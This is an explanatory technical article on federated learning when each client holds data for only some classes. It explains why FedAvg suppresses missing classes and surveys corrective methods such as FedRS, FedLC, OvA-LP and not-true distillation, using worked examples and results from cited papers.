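# Federated learning when each client sees only some classes

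## What does it mean to train on some classes and be tested on all of them?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the result to a coordinating server. The server merges the results and sends the merged version back, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), who worked at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training material but much of it is private. Organisations face the same difficulty because data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR often keep raw records inside one institution or country. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) calls these isolated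 stores data silos.

Suppose ten hospitals want a program that identifies which of ten lung diseases a chest X-ray shows. Each hospital specialises, so its archive covers only two of the diseases, but patients with any of the ten can come to any hospital. The hospitals are not allowed to send each other their X-rays. Which of the other eight diseases a hospital's program can recognise therefore depends on what information the other nine hospitals share, and in what form.

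### Data that differ from client to client

Data is independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every example is drawn separately from the same distribution. If hospitals pooled their X-rays, shuffled them and dealt them out again, each hospital would hold i.i.d. data, with different images drawn from the same mix of diseases. The model's loss (a measure of its error) on any one client's data would then equal, on average, its loss on all the clients' data. Real clients' data is seldom i.i.d. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines data as non-i.i.d. when the joint distribution P_i(x, y) of inputs x and labels y differs from client i to client j.

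Clients' data can differ in more than one way. Hospitals with different scanners produce different-looking images of the same disease, so their inputs differ. With label skew, clients differ in how often each class occurs, P_i(y), but examples of a given class look alike everywhere, so P(x | y) is the same for all clients. The ten hospitals have extreme label skew, because each has no cases of eight of the ten diseases.

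### How a classifier chooses a class

A neural-network classifier first turns an image into a list of numbers, its features h. The last layer holds one weight vector w_c for each class c and computes a raw score, or logit, z_c = w_c · h. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three diseases become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and the model predicts the disease with the highest probability. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. Gradient descent reduces this loss by changing the weights in small steps. Since the probabilities must add up to one, each step that raises the probability of the correct class also lowers the combined probability of the others.

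### One round of FedAvg

McMahan and colleagues proposed the federated averaging algorithm, or FedAvg, and researchers still compare other algorithms against it. All clients use the same network architecture. One round runs as follows.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current model weights.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes.
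3. The clients send their changed weights back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples: w = Σ_i (n_i / n) w_i, where client i has n_i examples and the clients in the round have n between them.

A hospital with 3,000 X-rays therefore counts three times as much as one with 1,000.

If all clients took part and each made only one gradient step on its full dataset, the averaged model would be exactly the one produced by a single step on the pooled data, however unevenly the classes were divided among clients. But communication is slow, so clients make many steps between averages, and the two models are no longer guaranteed to match. Averaging two trained networks doesn't always produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard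 set of digit images. The average was bad when the networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, its loss on the full training set was well below that of either network. This is why every round begins from a common model. However, both networks had trained on i.i.d. samples, so the experiment doesn't show whether averaging works when clients have different classes.

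### The setting, formally

Let C be the number of classes and O_i the set of classes for which client i has training examples. The remaining classes are its missing classes, M_i. *MAP* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds three conditions: every class belongs to at least one O_i, images of a class look alike at all clients, and the test set has the same number of examples of each of the C classes.

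Breitholtz, Listo Zec and Johansson (2025), in *Federated Learning with Heterogeneous and Private Label Sets*, study the same problem and also consider whether clients know the full list of classes. The list is public in the usual version and in the hospital example, where every hospital knows the names of all ten diseases but has cases of only some. Competing drug companies, however, might want a joint model of adverse reactions and still refuse to reveal which compounds they work on.

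Even if every class is held by at least one client, two classes may never occur at the same client, in which case no client has trained a model to tell them apart. Breitholtz and colleagues argue that a server could assemble a perfect overall classifier from perfect client classifiers as long as the clients jointly cover all classes. Their derivation shows that a perfect client classifier gives the right odds between any two classes that client holds, but it does not determine the odds between classes that no client holds together. Suppose one hospital has data only on tuberculosis and pneumonia, another has data only on emphysema and fibrosis, and both classifiers return 50–50 for the same X-ray. The patient could have a disease from either pair. The argument holds only if the class sets overlap enough to link every class to every other, or if the missing comparison comes from another source.

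Some medical tasks avoid this problem. In *multi-label* classification, an image can show several diseases, and the model makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each. *One Round Is All You Need* (2026) uses such a task with eight clients and eight classes, and withholds the labels of one, three, five or seven classes from each client. When seven are withheld, only one client has labels for each class.

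### The ceiling for a client on its own

Take a client with k of the C classes and no contact with the others. On a balanced test set its accuracy is the plain average of its accuracies on the separate classes:

accuracy = (1/C) × (sum over its own k classes + sum over the C − k missing classes)

Ordinary training never teaches the model to answer with a missing class. Li and colleagues show in *MAP* that each training image pushes the weight vectors of the other classes away from its features, and only images of a class pull that class's vector closer. A missing class has no images, so its vector is only pushed away and the model's accuracy on that class is practically zero. The k classes in the first sum contribute at most 1 each, so the total cannot exceed k/C. For a hospital that sees two of ten diseases, this limit is 20%. If it diagnoses those two correctly 95% of the time, it scores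 19% on the full test.

The bound depends on the test set being balanced. If a hospital's two diseases made up 60% of the test cases, its ceiling would be 60%. The bound also depends on the model answering only with classes it has examples of. If a hospital could spot every unfamiliar X-ray and then guessed among its eight missing diseases, it would be right on one in eight of the remaining 80%, which would raise its expected score from 20% to 30%. With only one missing class, spotting the unfamiliar cases would be enough for a perfect score. To do better than such guessing, the client needs information from outside.

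### Learning from another model's scores

This information can take the form of averaged weights or of predictions. The technique for learning from predictions is distillation, which trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output scores of another, the teacher, instead of hard labels. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that the scores for wrong answers also contain information, which hard labels lack. For example, a good model shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one still far larger than it gives "carrot".

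Such small probabilities have almost no effect on the loss, so Hinton and colleagues divide all logits by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from above give 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, and 42%, 33% and 25% at T = 4. The student trains on these softer targets at the same temperature, then uses T = 1 after training. On MNIST, the teacher made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on hard labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's soft targets.

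Hinton and colleagues then removed every image of the digit 3 from the student's training material. The student still misclassified only 133 of the 1,010 test 3s. Most of its errors occurred because the constant that the last layer adds to the score for "3" was much too low. After they raised it, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right, although it had never trained on one. When the student trained only on 7s and 8s, a similar correction reduced its error rate over all ten digits from 47.3% to 13.2%.

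So a model can learn a class from a teacher's scores on images of other classes, and its accuracy can far exceed the k/C ceiling. Two features of the experiment favored this result. Hinton and colleagues chose the correction that worked best on the test set, and the teacher had trained on all ten digits. The ten hospitals have no such teacher. In federated distillation, where clients exchange predictions instead of weights, the server has to build one from models that each lack most of the classes.

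### When only a subclass is missing

A hospital may have many pneumonia cases, all bacterial, and then have to recognise a viral case as pneumonia. Its training data include the class but are missing one of its subclasses. *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) gives the example of a model that has to recognise Dalmatians as dogs after training on poodles and terriers. The distribution of inputs labelled "pneumonia", P(x | y), differs between clients, so this is not formally label skew at the level of the classes tested.

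The k/C ceiling does not apply here because every label occurs in the client's training data. The client could in principle classify every test example correctly. Its actual accuracy depends on how well the features it learned from one subclass fit the others, which can only be determined by experiment.

The clearest measurements come from ordinary training on a single machine. For their BREEDS tests, Santurkar and colleagues grouped the classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection, into broader ones, then trained models on a random half of the subclasses and tested them on the other half. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people doing a simplified version of the task lost little accuracy. When the researchers retrained only the last layer on images of the new subclasses, the models regained some of the lost accuracy. The features therefore carry over to some extent, but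 a client could not do this retraining alone because it has no images of the missing subclasses.

Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, ran similar tests on several datasets. Some of their results for the ResNet family of image networks:

| Dataset and model | Classes | Accuracy, seen subclasses | Accuracy, unseen subclasses | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
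| CIFAR-100 (small photos), ResNet-18 | 20 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 5% |
| Living-17 (from BREEDS), ResNet-50 | 17 | 89.2% | 56.8% | 6% |
| iNaturalist (species photos), ResNet-50 | 25 | 76.2% | 63.6% | 4% |

Accuracy on unseen subclasses is far above chance in every case, whereas accuracy on a missing class would have been about zero. The loss is smallest on iNaturalist, whose training set averages more than a hundred species per class, compared with two subclasses per class in Living-17. Su and colleagues also link dense sampling to small losses. This is discouraging for federated clients, which may hold just one subclass of each class. In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), for example, a client with pictures of wolves must classify lions as "large carnivores". On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 40 points but the model's average confidence fell by only 12, so the probabilities such a client reports give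 little warning that its predictions are unreliable.

### Which model, tested on what?

Researchers use "accuracy" to mean three different quantities. The first is the accuracy of the single global model on all C classes. The second is the accuracy of each client's own model on all C classes, averaged over clients. Li and Wang measure this because their clients use networks of different designs, so there is no global model. The third is the accuracy of each client's model on only that client's own classes, which researchers call personalisation.

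A client's accuracy on its own classes can be excellent even if it has learned nothing from other clients. The isolated hospital that scores 19% on the full test scores 95% on its own classes. Accuracy on those classes is a sensible goal for a clinic that will only ever see two diseases, but only a test on all the classes can show whether any model has learned the missing ones. We therefore focus here on accuracy across all classes, measured for the global model and for each client's own model. The gap between the two depends on when they are measured, because under FedAvg a client starts each round with an exact copy of the global model and ends it with a copy trained further on its own few classes.

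### Two ways to divide a dataset

Real federated datasets are hard to obtain because of the same privacy concerns that motivate federated learning. Most experiments therefore divide a public dataset among simulated clients. This lets researchers set the degree of skew exactly, but makes the experiments somewhat less realistic.

The simpler method gives each client exactly k classes. It goes back to McMahan and colleagues, who sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two blocks. Most clients ended up with two digits, though about one in ten would draw both blocks from the same digit. In the general version that Li and colleagues describe in their study of data silos, each client draws k classes at random, and the clients that drew a class share its images equally. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, so if two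 clients draw "cat", each gets 2,500 cat images, and if four do, each gets 1,250. The draw needs a safeguard to ensure that every class goes to at least one client. With ten clients, k = 2 and fully independent draws, any given class would have about an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10) of going to no client, which would leave no images of it to train on.

The other method draws the shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of positive fractions that add up to one. Smaller values of its parameter make the fractions more uneven. Li and colleagues draw one list per class and use it to divide that class among the clients. With four clients and a draw of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, the clients get 3,500, 1,250, 200 and 50 of the 5,000 cat pictures. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*,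 draw one list per client instead. Each of their 100 clients has 500 images, so a client that draws 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 for four classes, and almost nothing for the other six, gets 300, 150, 40 and 10 images of those four. As the parameter approaches zero, each client holds a single class, and as it grows, all clients become alike.

A Dirichlet split can leave a client with few examples of a class or none, and the parameter alone does not show which. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), on an efficient way of fine-tuning large models, uses the value 0.5 for severe skew and applies it to each class separately. Hsu and colleagues multiply their parameter by each class's overall share, so with ten equally common classes a value of 0.5 becomes 0.05 per class. For a client with 500 images, about seven of the ten classes would, on average, have a share too small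 to yield even one image under Hsu and colleagues' formula, compared with about one under the other.

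## Why does averaging models fail when each client lacks some classes?

In each round of FedAvg, a client trains a model that covers all C classes, but it has images of only a few. These images only push the missing classes' weight vectors away, as they do when a client trains alone. The gradient of the loss shows how strong the push is and how it affects other images.

### What one image does to each class

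For an image with features h and correct class y, the loss is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The first term falls when the correct class's logit rises, and the second falls when any logit drops. *Re-Weighted Softmax Cross-Entropy to Control Forgetting in Federated Learning* (2023) identifies the second term as the reason a client's model learns never to predict classes the client lacks.

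Let 1[y=c] equal 1 if c is the correct class and 0 otherwise. A small increase in z_c changes the loss at the rate p_c − 1[y=c]. Since z_c = w_c · h, the gradient with respect to w_c is (p_c − 1[y=c]) h. Gradient descent moves the other way, so with learning rate η one image changes the weight vector of class c as follows:

w_c ← w_c + η (1[y=c] − p_c) h

During training, an image of class c adds a multiple of its features to w_c, the classifier's weight vector for that class. An image of any other class subtracts a multiple proportional to p_c, the probability the model assigns to class c. A client with no images of class c therefore only subtracts from w_c.

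For an image the client has never seen, with features h′, the update changes the logit of class c by η (1[y=c] − p_c) h · h′. Many networks set negative features to zero before the last layer, so h · h′ cannot be negative. If the features stay fixed, training can then only lower a missing class's logit or leave it unchanged, even for images of that class.

The push is proportional to p_c, so it is strongest at the start of local training, when the model still gives the missing class some probability. Li and colleagues saw this when they trained a network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The gradients on the two missing classes' vectors were large at first and later nearly zero, and after one pass over the data the two vectors were almost identical. They also point out that missing classes affect what a client learns about the classes it does hold. A hospital without emphysema cases has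 no images that would push its tuberculosis vector away from emphysema, so its model doesn't learn to tell the two apart.

### Three hospitals with one disease each

Suppose hospitals A, B and C have only tuberculosis, pneumonia and emphysema cases respectively, in equal numbers. The network describes each X-ray with four features. The first three each indicate one disease, and the fourth is present in every X-ray:

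- tuberculosis: h = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- pneumonia: h = (0, 1, 0, 1)
- emphysema: h = (0, 0, 1, 1)

Only the last layer trains, with a learning rate of 1. Its weights start at zero, so each disease begins with a probability of 1/3.

After one step at hospital A, the tuberculosis vector is 2/3 times the tuberculosis features, and each of the other two vectors is −1/3 times those features. A pneumonia X-ray shares the fourth feature with the training images, so its logits become 2/3 for tuberculosis and −1/3 for each of the other classes. Hospital A's model now assigns this patient a 58% probability of tuberculosis. After five steps, the probability is 74% for tuberculosis and 13% for pneumonia.

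The average of the three models is much better. In the averaged tuberculosis vector, hospital A's pull on the fourth feature exactly cancels the pushes from B and C, leaving only the features that distinguish the diseases.

| Training | Probability of the correct disease |
|---|---|
| One step on pooled data | 41% |
| One step at each hospital, then average | 41% |
| Five steps on pooled data | 65% |
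| Five steps at each hospital, then average | 47% |
| Five steps at A and B only, then average, tested on emphysema | 17% |

The third and fourth rows differ because each hospital's own task is easy. Hospital A's model only has to learn to answer "tuberculosis" every time. After five steps it gives that answer with 94% confidence on the hospital's own images, which leaves little error to learn from. On the pooled data, the model still has to separate three diseases, so its gradients stay large.

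With hospital C absent, nothing offsets the pushes on emphysema, and its probability falls to about half of what it was before training.

### One step against many

The first two rows show the match described earlier between one averaged step and one step on the pooled data. It holds because the pooled loss f(w) is the weighted average of the clients' losses F_i(w), so their gradients average in the same way:

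Σ_i (n_i / n) (w − η ∇F_i(w)) = w − η ∇f(w)

But after that first step, each client computes its next gradient at its own weights, so these gradients no longer average to the gradient on the pooled data.

The equality also requires the loss on each example to depend only on the weights and that example. Batch normalisation, a common network component, breaks this condition because it rescales features by the mean and variance of the current batch. A batch of only tuberculosis images has different statistics from a mixed batch. Hsieh, Phanishayee and colleagues found in *The Non-IID Data Quagmire of Decentralized Machine Learning* (2019) that label skew was especially harmful to networks with batch normalisation. Replacing it with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each example, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

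In McMahan and colleagues' formulation, a client that makes E passes over its n_i examples in batches of B takes E·n_i/B steps per round. For example, a client with 500 images takes 50 steps if it makes five passes in batches of 50.

Many clients also sit out each round. Phones, for example, usually take part only while they are charging and on unmetered wi-fi. Suppose 100 clients hold one class each, with ten clients for each of ten classes, and the server draws ten clients per round. Each class then has a 33% chance of having no client in that round, so about three of the ten classes would typically be missing, like emphysema in the last row of the table.

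### Forgetting in every round

A network that trains on one task after another often loses its ability at the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Preservation of the Global Knowledge by Not-True Distillation in Federated Learning*, showed that something similar happens under FedAvg. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients and trained for 200 rounds, with ten random clients making five passes over their data in each round. With i.i.d. data, the global model recognised all ten classes about equally well in every round. With a Dirichlet split of parameter 0.1, its accuracy on a class it had just classified well often dropped steeply in the next round. The gap between a class's best earlier accuracy and its final accuracy, averaged over all classes, grew as the split became more skewed.

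They then tested the clients' models on two mixtures of classes. One was the client's own mixture, with shares p_c. The other gave each class the share (1 − p_c)/(C − 1), so the classes the client has least of get the most weight. If a hospital has cases of only two of ten diseases, in equal numbers, each missing disease makes up 11.1% of this second test and each of its own makes up 5.6%. Local training improved accuracy on the client's own mixture and sharply reduced it on the other. The averaged model was also worse on the second mixture than the global model from before the round, so averaging did not undo the loss. *Flashback* (2024) likewise finds forgetting in both local training and aggregation.

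In *Towards Fast and Stable Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2023) measured forgetting for each class as the fraction of the global model's accuracy lost during one client's local training. If accuracy on "cat" drops from 60% to 3%, the forgetting degree is 0.95. They used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and ten passes per round. For classes missing from a client's data, the degree was close to 1, so local training erased nearly all of the global model's accuracy on them. The degree was almost as high for classes with only a few images on the client. Accuracy improved on the client's most common classes.

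### How rare is too rare?

*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022), which introduces a corrected training loss called FedLC, explains why a few images may not protect a class. Suppose a client has n_j images of a common class j and n_r images of a rare class r, with average features h_j and h_r. Adding up the updates to w_r gives two opposing effects on the score of a typical image of r:

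- The rare images raise it in proportion to n_r (1 − p_r) ‖h_r‖², where p_r is the average probability the model gives class r on images of r.
- The common images lower it in proportion to n_j q_r (h_r · h_j), where q_r is the average probability the model gives class r on images of j.

The common images win when

n_j / n_r > D, where D = (1 − p_r) ‖h_r‖² / (q_r h_r · h_j)

The paper calls D the deviation bound. When n_j/n_r is far above D, training is likely to lower the rare class's score on its own images and raise other classes' scores on them. For example, if p_r is 0.6, q_r is 0.05, ‖h_r‖² is 2 and h_r · h_j is 1, then D is 16. A client with 1,000 images of the common class would raise the rare class's score if it had 100 images of the rare class (a ratio of 10), but lower that score if it had 50 (a ratio of 20). A missing class is the limiting case, since the ratio exceeds any D as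 n_r falls to zero.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They took a client with nearly 5,000 images and gradually reduced one common class from 20% of its data to 1%. The benefit of local training for that class shrank steadily, and at about 5% the model suddenly began to forget it. For a class with only about ten images, removing them all made little lasting difference. The inequality would produce such an abrupt change, because the net effect reverses once the ratio passes D. But D changes with the probabilities and features, and they tested only one client and two classes, so 5% is not a general rule.

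### Weight divergence

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, tried to predict the damage from the clients' label distributions alone. They trained one model with FedAvg and another on the pooled data, both from the same initial weights, and defined

weight divergence = ‖w_FedAvg − w_pooled‖ / ‖w_pooled‖

They then derived an upper bound on the numerator. Let Δ_m be the distance between the two sets of weights after round m, and let each client take T steps per round:

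Δ_m ≤ Σ_i (n_i/n) a_i^T Δ_{m−1} + η Σ_i (n_i/n) d_i Σ_{j=1}^{T−1} a_i^j g_j

The terms are:

- d_i = Σ_c |P_i(c) − P(c)|, the distance between client i's class shares and those of the whole population.
- a_i = 1 + η Σ_c P_i(c) λ_c, where λ_c limits how fast the gradient for class c can change as the weights change.
- g_j, the size of the largest gradient for any single class, evaluated along the pooled model's path.

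The first part of the bound multiplies the existing divergence. If a_i is 1.01, 100 local steps multiply that divergence by 2.7 and 500 steps by about 145. The second part adds new divergence in proportion to d_i. When T = 1, the inner sum is empty, so two models that start equal stay equal, which matches the single-step calculation.

For a client with equal shares of k classes out of C equally common ones, the distance is easy to work out. Each of its own classes exceeds the population share by 1/k − 1/C, and each missing class falls short by 1/C:

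d = k (1/k − 1/C) + (C − k)/C = 2 (1 − k/C)

With ten classes, this is 1.8 for a client with one class, 1.6 for a client with two, and 0 for a client with all ten in equal shares.

Zhao and colleagues tested eight distances with ten clients and small convolutional networks. Every client took part in all 500 rounds, so absent clients played no role. Mean accuracies on CIFAR-10, MNIST and a set of ten spoken keywords were:

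| Label distance | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 98.6% | 85.0% |
| 0.72 | 80.2% | 98.5% | 84.1% |
| 1.44 | 73.8% | 98.0% | 79.8% |
| 1.62 | 69.1% | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 54.4% | 96.2% | 58.3% |
| 1.8 | 44.0% | 92.2% | 44.8% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 37 points in total, 25 of them as the distance rose from 1.62 to 1.8. With ten equally common classes, a distance of 1.764 is possible only if one class makes up 98.2% of the client's data. Each client had 5,000 images, so replacing 90 of them with images of other classes raised accuracy from 44.0% to 54.4%. The steep drop at high distances led Zhao and colleagues to propose giving all clients a small shared dataset.

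Even with one class per client, the averaged model's 44% accuracy is far above the 10% that a client could reach alone, so averaging does pass on considerable knowledge. On MNIST, an easier task, accuracy fell little until the last step. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) also reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as label skew increased, while accuracy on MNIST barely declined except when each client had a single label.

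More local training did not always lower accuracy. With one class per client, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 44.4% with five passes per round and 43.9% with one. But one pass in batches of 100 is already 50 steps, after which a client with a single class may have little left to learn. With batches of 10, or 500 steps per pass, accuracy was only 32.8%.

### What the bound does not prove

The bound is an upper limit on how far the weights can diverge, so the actual divergence may be smaller. It also doesn't directly measure accuracy, since two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. It assumes that all clients take part, so it doesn't cover client absences, which make forgetting worse.

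The label distance also treats a missing class much like a rare one. Zhao and colleagues concluded that accuracy depends on the distance and not on the distribution behind it, but one of their own results is hard to reconcile with this. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 67.0% with clients that each had exactly two classes, a distance of 1.6, and 69.1% at a distance of 1.62, although a larger distance should mean lower accuracy. The two-class clients had no images of the other eight classes, whereas at 1.62 one class makes up 91% of each client's data and the other 9% can include several more classes. The gap is small, though, and the two figures come from separate experiments.

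A more basic objection is that clients' errors can cancel, as they did on the fourth feature in the three-hospital example. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data*, Wang, Das and colleagues (2022) argue that theories based on how much clients' gradients differ are often too pessimistic for this reason. These theories use the average size of the clients' deviations, but the size of the average deviation is what matters. If one client moves a weight up by 5 and another moves it down by 5, the average size of the moves is 5, but the averaged weight doesn't change.

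Wang and colleagues constructed a regression problem in which the clients' gradients can differ by any amount and yet, with enough clients, FedAvg converges as if the data were homogeneous. They propose measuring instead how far the average model moves when all clients start at the best global model and train locally. On several realistic federated datasets, it hardly moved.

Wang and colleagues' regression problem assumes that the relation between input and label, P(y | x), is the same for every client. Missing classes violate this assumption. If an X-ray fits tuberculosis and pneumonia equally well, its label is certain to be tuberculosis at a hospital with only tuberculosis cases and pneumonia at a hospital with only pneumonia cases. They also accept that on artificially divided datasets, greater differences between clients are associated with worse convergence. Their argument is therefore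 a good reason not to use Zhao and colleagues' curve to predict results in real deployments, but it offers little reassurance when classes are entirely missing.

Another possibility is that label skew only delays learning. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, concludes that skew mainly slows convergence and that final accuracy suffers when the number of rounds is limited. In one of its examples, training on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, takes roughly 400 to 1,000 rounds to stabilise, and accuracy still ends about 8 points below that on the undivided version. Since writers also differ in handwriting, label skew may not explain the whole gap.

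Zhao and colleagues took a network already trained on pooled CIFAR-10 data and continued training it with FedAvg on clients with one class each. Its accuracy fell and ended at 61.7%, compared with 81.5% for pooled training. If skew only slowed training, the network's accuracy should not have fallen.

### Pretrained networks have the same problem

These experiments trained small networks, mostly from scratch. Today an organisation would more likely start from a large pretrained model, whose features already separate many classes. But better features do not remove the pushes on the last layer.

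Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026), in *HE-OFT*, encountered this when fine-tuning a pretrained language model to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Ten clients each trained a last layer from the same random starting weights, and the server averaged their changes once. Accuracy was 66.9% with a Dirichlet parameter of 1.0, 58.5% at 0.3, 44.3% at 0.1 and 37.8% at 0.05. Training on the pooled data gave 88.7%. Kanpak and colleagues attribute the loss to each client lowering the logits of categories it never sees, so that the average suppresses every category that some client lacks. If only one of ten equally large clients has a category, the client raising its logit has a weight of one tenth in the average, while those lowering it have nine tenths. *HE-OFT* therefore changes the averaging so that only clients with examples of a category determine its weights.

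They averaged only once, so there were no later rounds to repair the damage. Park, Yeo and Lee (2025) ran 50 rounds in *OvA-LP*, with all 100 clients taking part in each. They froze a large pretrained image network and trained only a softmax layer on top of it, on CIFAR-100. Across three severe forms of skew, including one and two classes per client, the model kept an average of only 56.3% of the accuracy it reached with i.i.d. data. Because the features were fixed and every client took part in every round, the drop in accuracy must have come from local training of the last layer.

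## Can changes to local training protect the missing classes?

If local training of the last layer causes the damage, the natural fix is to change the loss that each client minimises. Most of the methods below keep FedAvg's rounds as they are, but they differ in how far they let a client's training affect the classes it doesn't have.

### Weakening the push

Li and Zhan proposed the simplest repair, FedRS (for "restricted softmax"), in 2021. Each client multiplies the logits of its missing classes by a constant α between 0 and 1 before the softmax:

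p_c = exp(α_c z_c) / Σ_j exp(α_j z_j)

Here α_c is 1 for the client's own classes and α for the missing ones. A training step on one image then subtracts η α p_c h from a missing class's weight vector, instead of the η p_c h that ordinary softmax would subtract.

Suppose a hospital with no emphysema cases trains on a tuberculosis X-ray, and the model gives logits of 3 for tuberculosis, 1 for pneumonia and 2 for emphysema. Ordinary softmax gives emphysema a probability of 24%, and the push on the emphysema vector is proportional to that probability. With α = 0.7, the emphysema logit becomes 1.4 and the probability falls to 15%. Multiplying by α again leaves a push of 11%, less than half as strong as before. With α = 0, the emphysema vector doesn't move at all. The protection works best while the logit is positive. A logit of −2 becomes −1.4, which raises the probability, and the push grows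 slightly, from 0.6% to 0.7%.

FedRS slows the loss of a missing class but gives the client no new information about it. In *MAP*, Li and colleagues combine FedRS with an "inherited private model", a running average of a client's models from earlier rounds, which guides the client's next round of training. The private model is meant to raise accuracy on the classes the client already has, so only FedRS is aimed at the missing ones.

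FedLC, the corrected loss from *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration*, also covers classes that are rare but not missing. It subtracts an amount from each logit that depends on n_c, the client's number of images of class c:

L = −log [ exp(z_y − τ n_y^(−1/4)) / Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − τ n_j^(−1/4)) ]

With τ = 1, the method subtracts 0.1 from the logit of a class with 10,000 images and 0.5 from the logit of a class with 16. On an image of the rare class, the model must raise the correct logit by an extra 0.4 to reach the same loss. On an image of the common class, the larger subtraction means that training pushes the rare class's logit down less. The subtraction applies only in training, so the rare class keeps its extra score at test time.

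The exponent comes from a bound on the test error for two classes, 1/(d_y √n_y) + 1/(d_j √n_j). Here d is a class's margin, the gap between its score and the best competing score. If the sum of the two margins is fixed, the bound is lowest when each margin is proportional to its class's n^(−1/4).

For a missing class, n_c is zero and the subtracted amount is infinite, so the class drops out of the loss. The client no longer pushes the class's weight vector away, but nothing in the loss preserves what the global model had learned about the class, and the features fed into the classifier continue to change.

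In the FedLC paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, with 400 rounds and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, FedAvg reached 37.6% accuracy, FedRS 44.4% and FedLC 54.6%. With two classes per client, FedAvg reached 52.2%, FedRS 55.9% and FedLC 61.9%.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024) got a less favourable result for FedLC in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*. At the same Dirichlet parameter, FedLC scored 57.3%, below FedAvg's 62.9%. They attribute this to the many missing classes, which FedLC's loss leaves out. That can't be the whole explanation, because FedLC beat FedAvg by 55.1% to 44.6% when each client held two blocks of single-class data and so lacked most of the classes.

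### A separate classifier for each class

Softmax makes classes compete, because they share one denominator. Park and colleagues remove this competition in *OvA-LP* (for "one-vs-all" and "linear probing") by giving each class its own yes-or-no classifier on top of a frozen pretrained encoder. The classifier for class c computes

q_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_c · h))

and an image changes its weight vector by η (1[y=c] − q_c) h.

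By Park and colleagues' own formula, the imbalance between pulls and pushes remains, at least for missing classes, although they write that it disappears. A client without emphysema images still only pushes the emphysema vector away. Separate classifiers do change the pull. Under softmax, a hospital with only tuberculosis cases can reduce its loss by lowering the scores of the other nine diseases. Its probability for tuberculosis then approaches 1, and the pull on the tuberculosis vector fades. With separate classifiers, that pull continues until the tuberculosis score itself is high.

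In the first round, clients train each classifier only on images of its own class, so nothing pushes any vector away. From the second round on, they also train it on images of other classes, which widens the gaps between classes.

On the severe CIFAR-100 splits described above, the softmax layer averaged 53.7% accuracy. Separate classifiers raised this to 85.9%, and the two stages raised it to 86.3%, compared with 90.0% on i.i.d. data. Almost all of the gain came from separating the classes. The two stages mainly saved time, bringing the model close to its final accuracy after one round instead of 15.

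Park and colleagues also report much lower scores for two other federated fine-tuning methods, 33.2% for PFPT and 9.8% for FFT-MoE. This comparison is less informative than the one with softmax, which changes only the last layer and its training. PFPT and FFT-MoE both used smaller encoders, and PFPT trained only ten of the 100 clients per round.

The method depends on the frozen encoder because a client can't damage features it never trains. But the encoder must already separate the classes, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make up for a weak one. Convergence also slowed when only some of the clients took part in each round.

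### The global model as a teacher

The global model that a client receives each round may recognise classes the client lacks, but ordinary local training soon erases that ability. To prevent this, the client can keep an unchanged copy of the global model and use distillation to keep its own model's outputs close to the copy's. The client compares the two models on its own images, so it needs no public dataset. A model's scores on images of other classes still contain information about an absent class, as Hinton and colleagues showed with the missing 3s.

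Lee and colleagues, who measured forgetting under FedAvg, proposed FedNTD, for "not-true distillation". For each image, both models' logits go through a softmax that leaves out the correct class y:

q_c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j / T)

The client then minimises the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty for departing from the teacher's distribution q^g:

L = −log p_y + β Σ_{c≠y} q^g_c log(q^g_c / q_c)

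The label thus determines what the model learns about the correct class, and the teacher determines how the remaining probability divides among the others.

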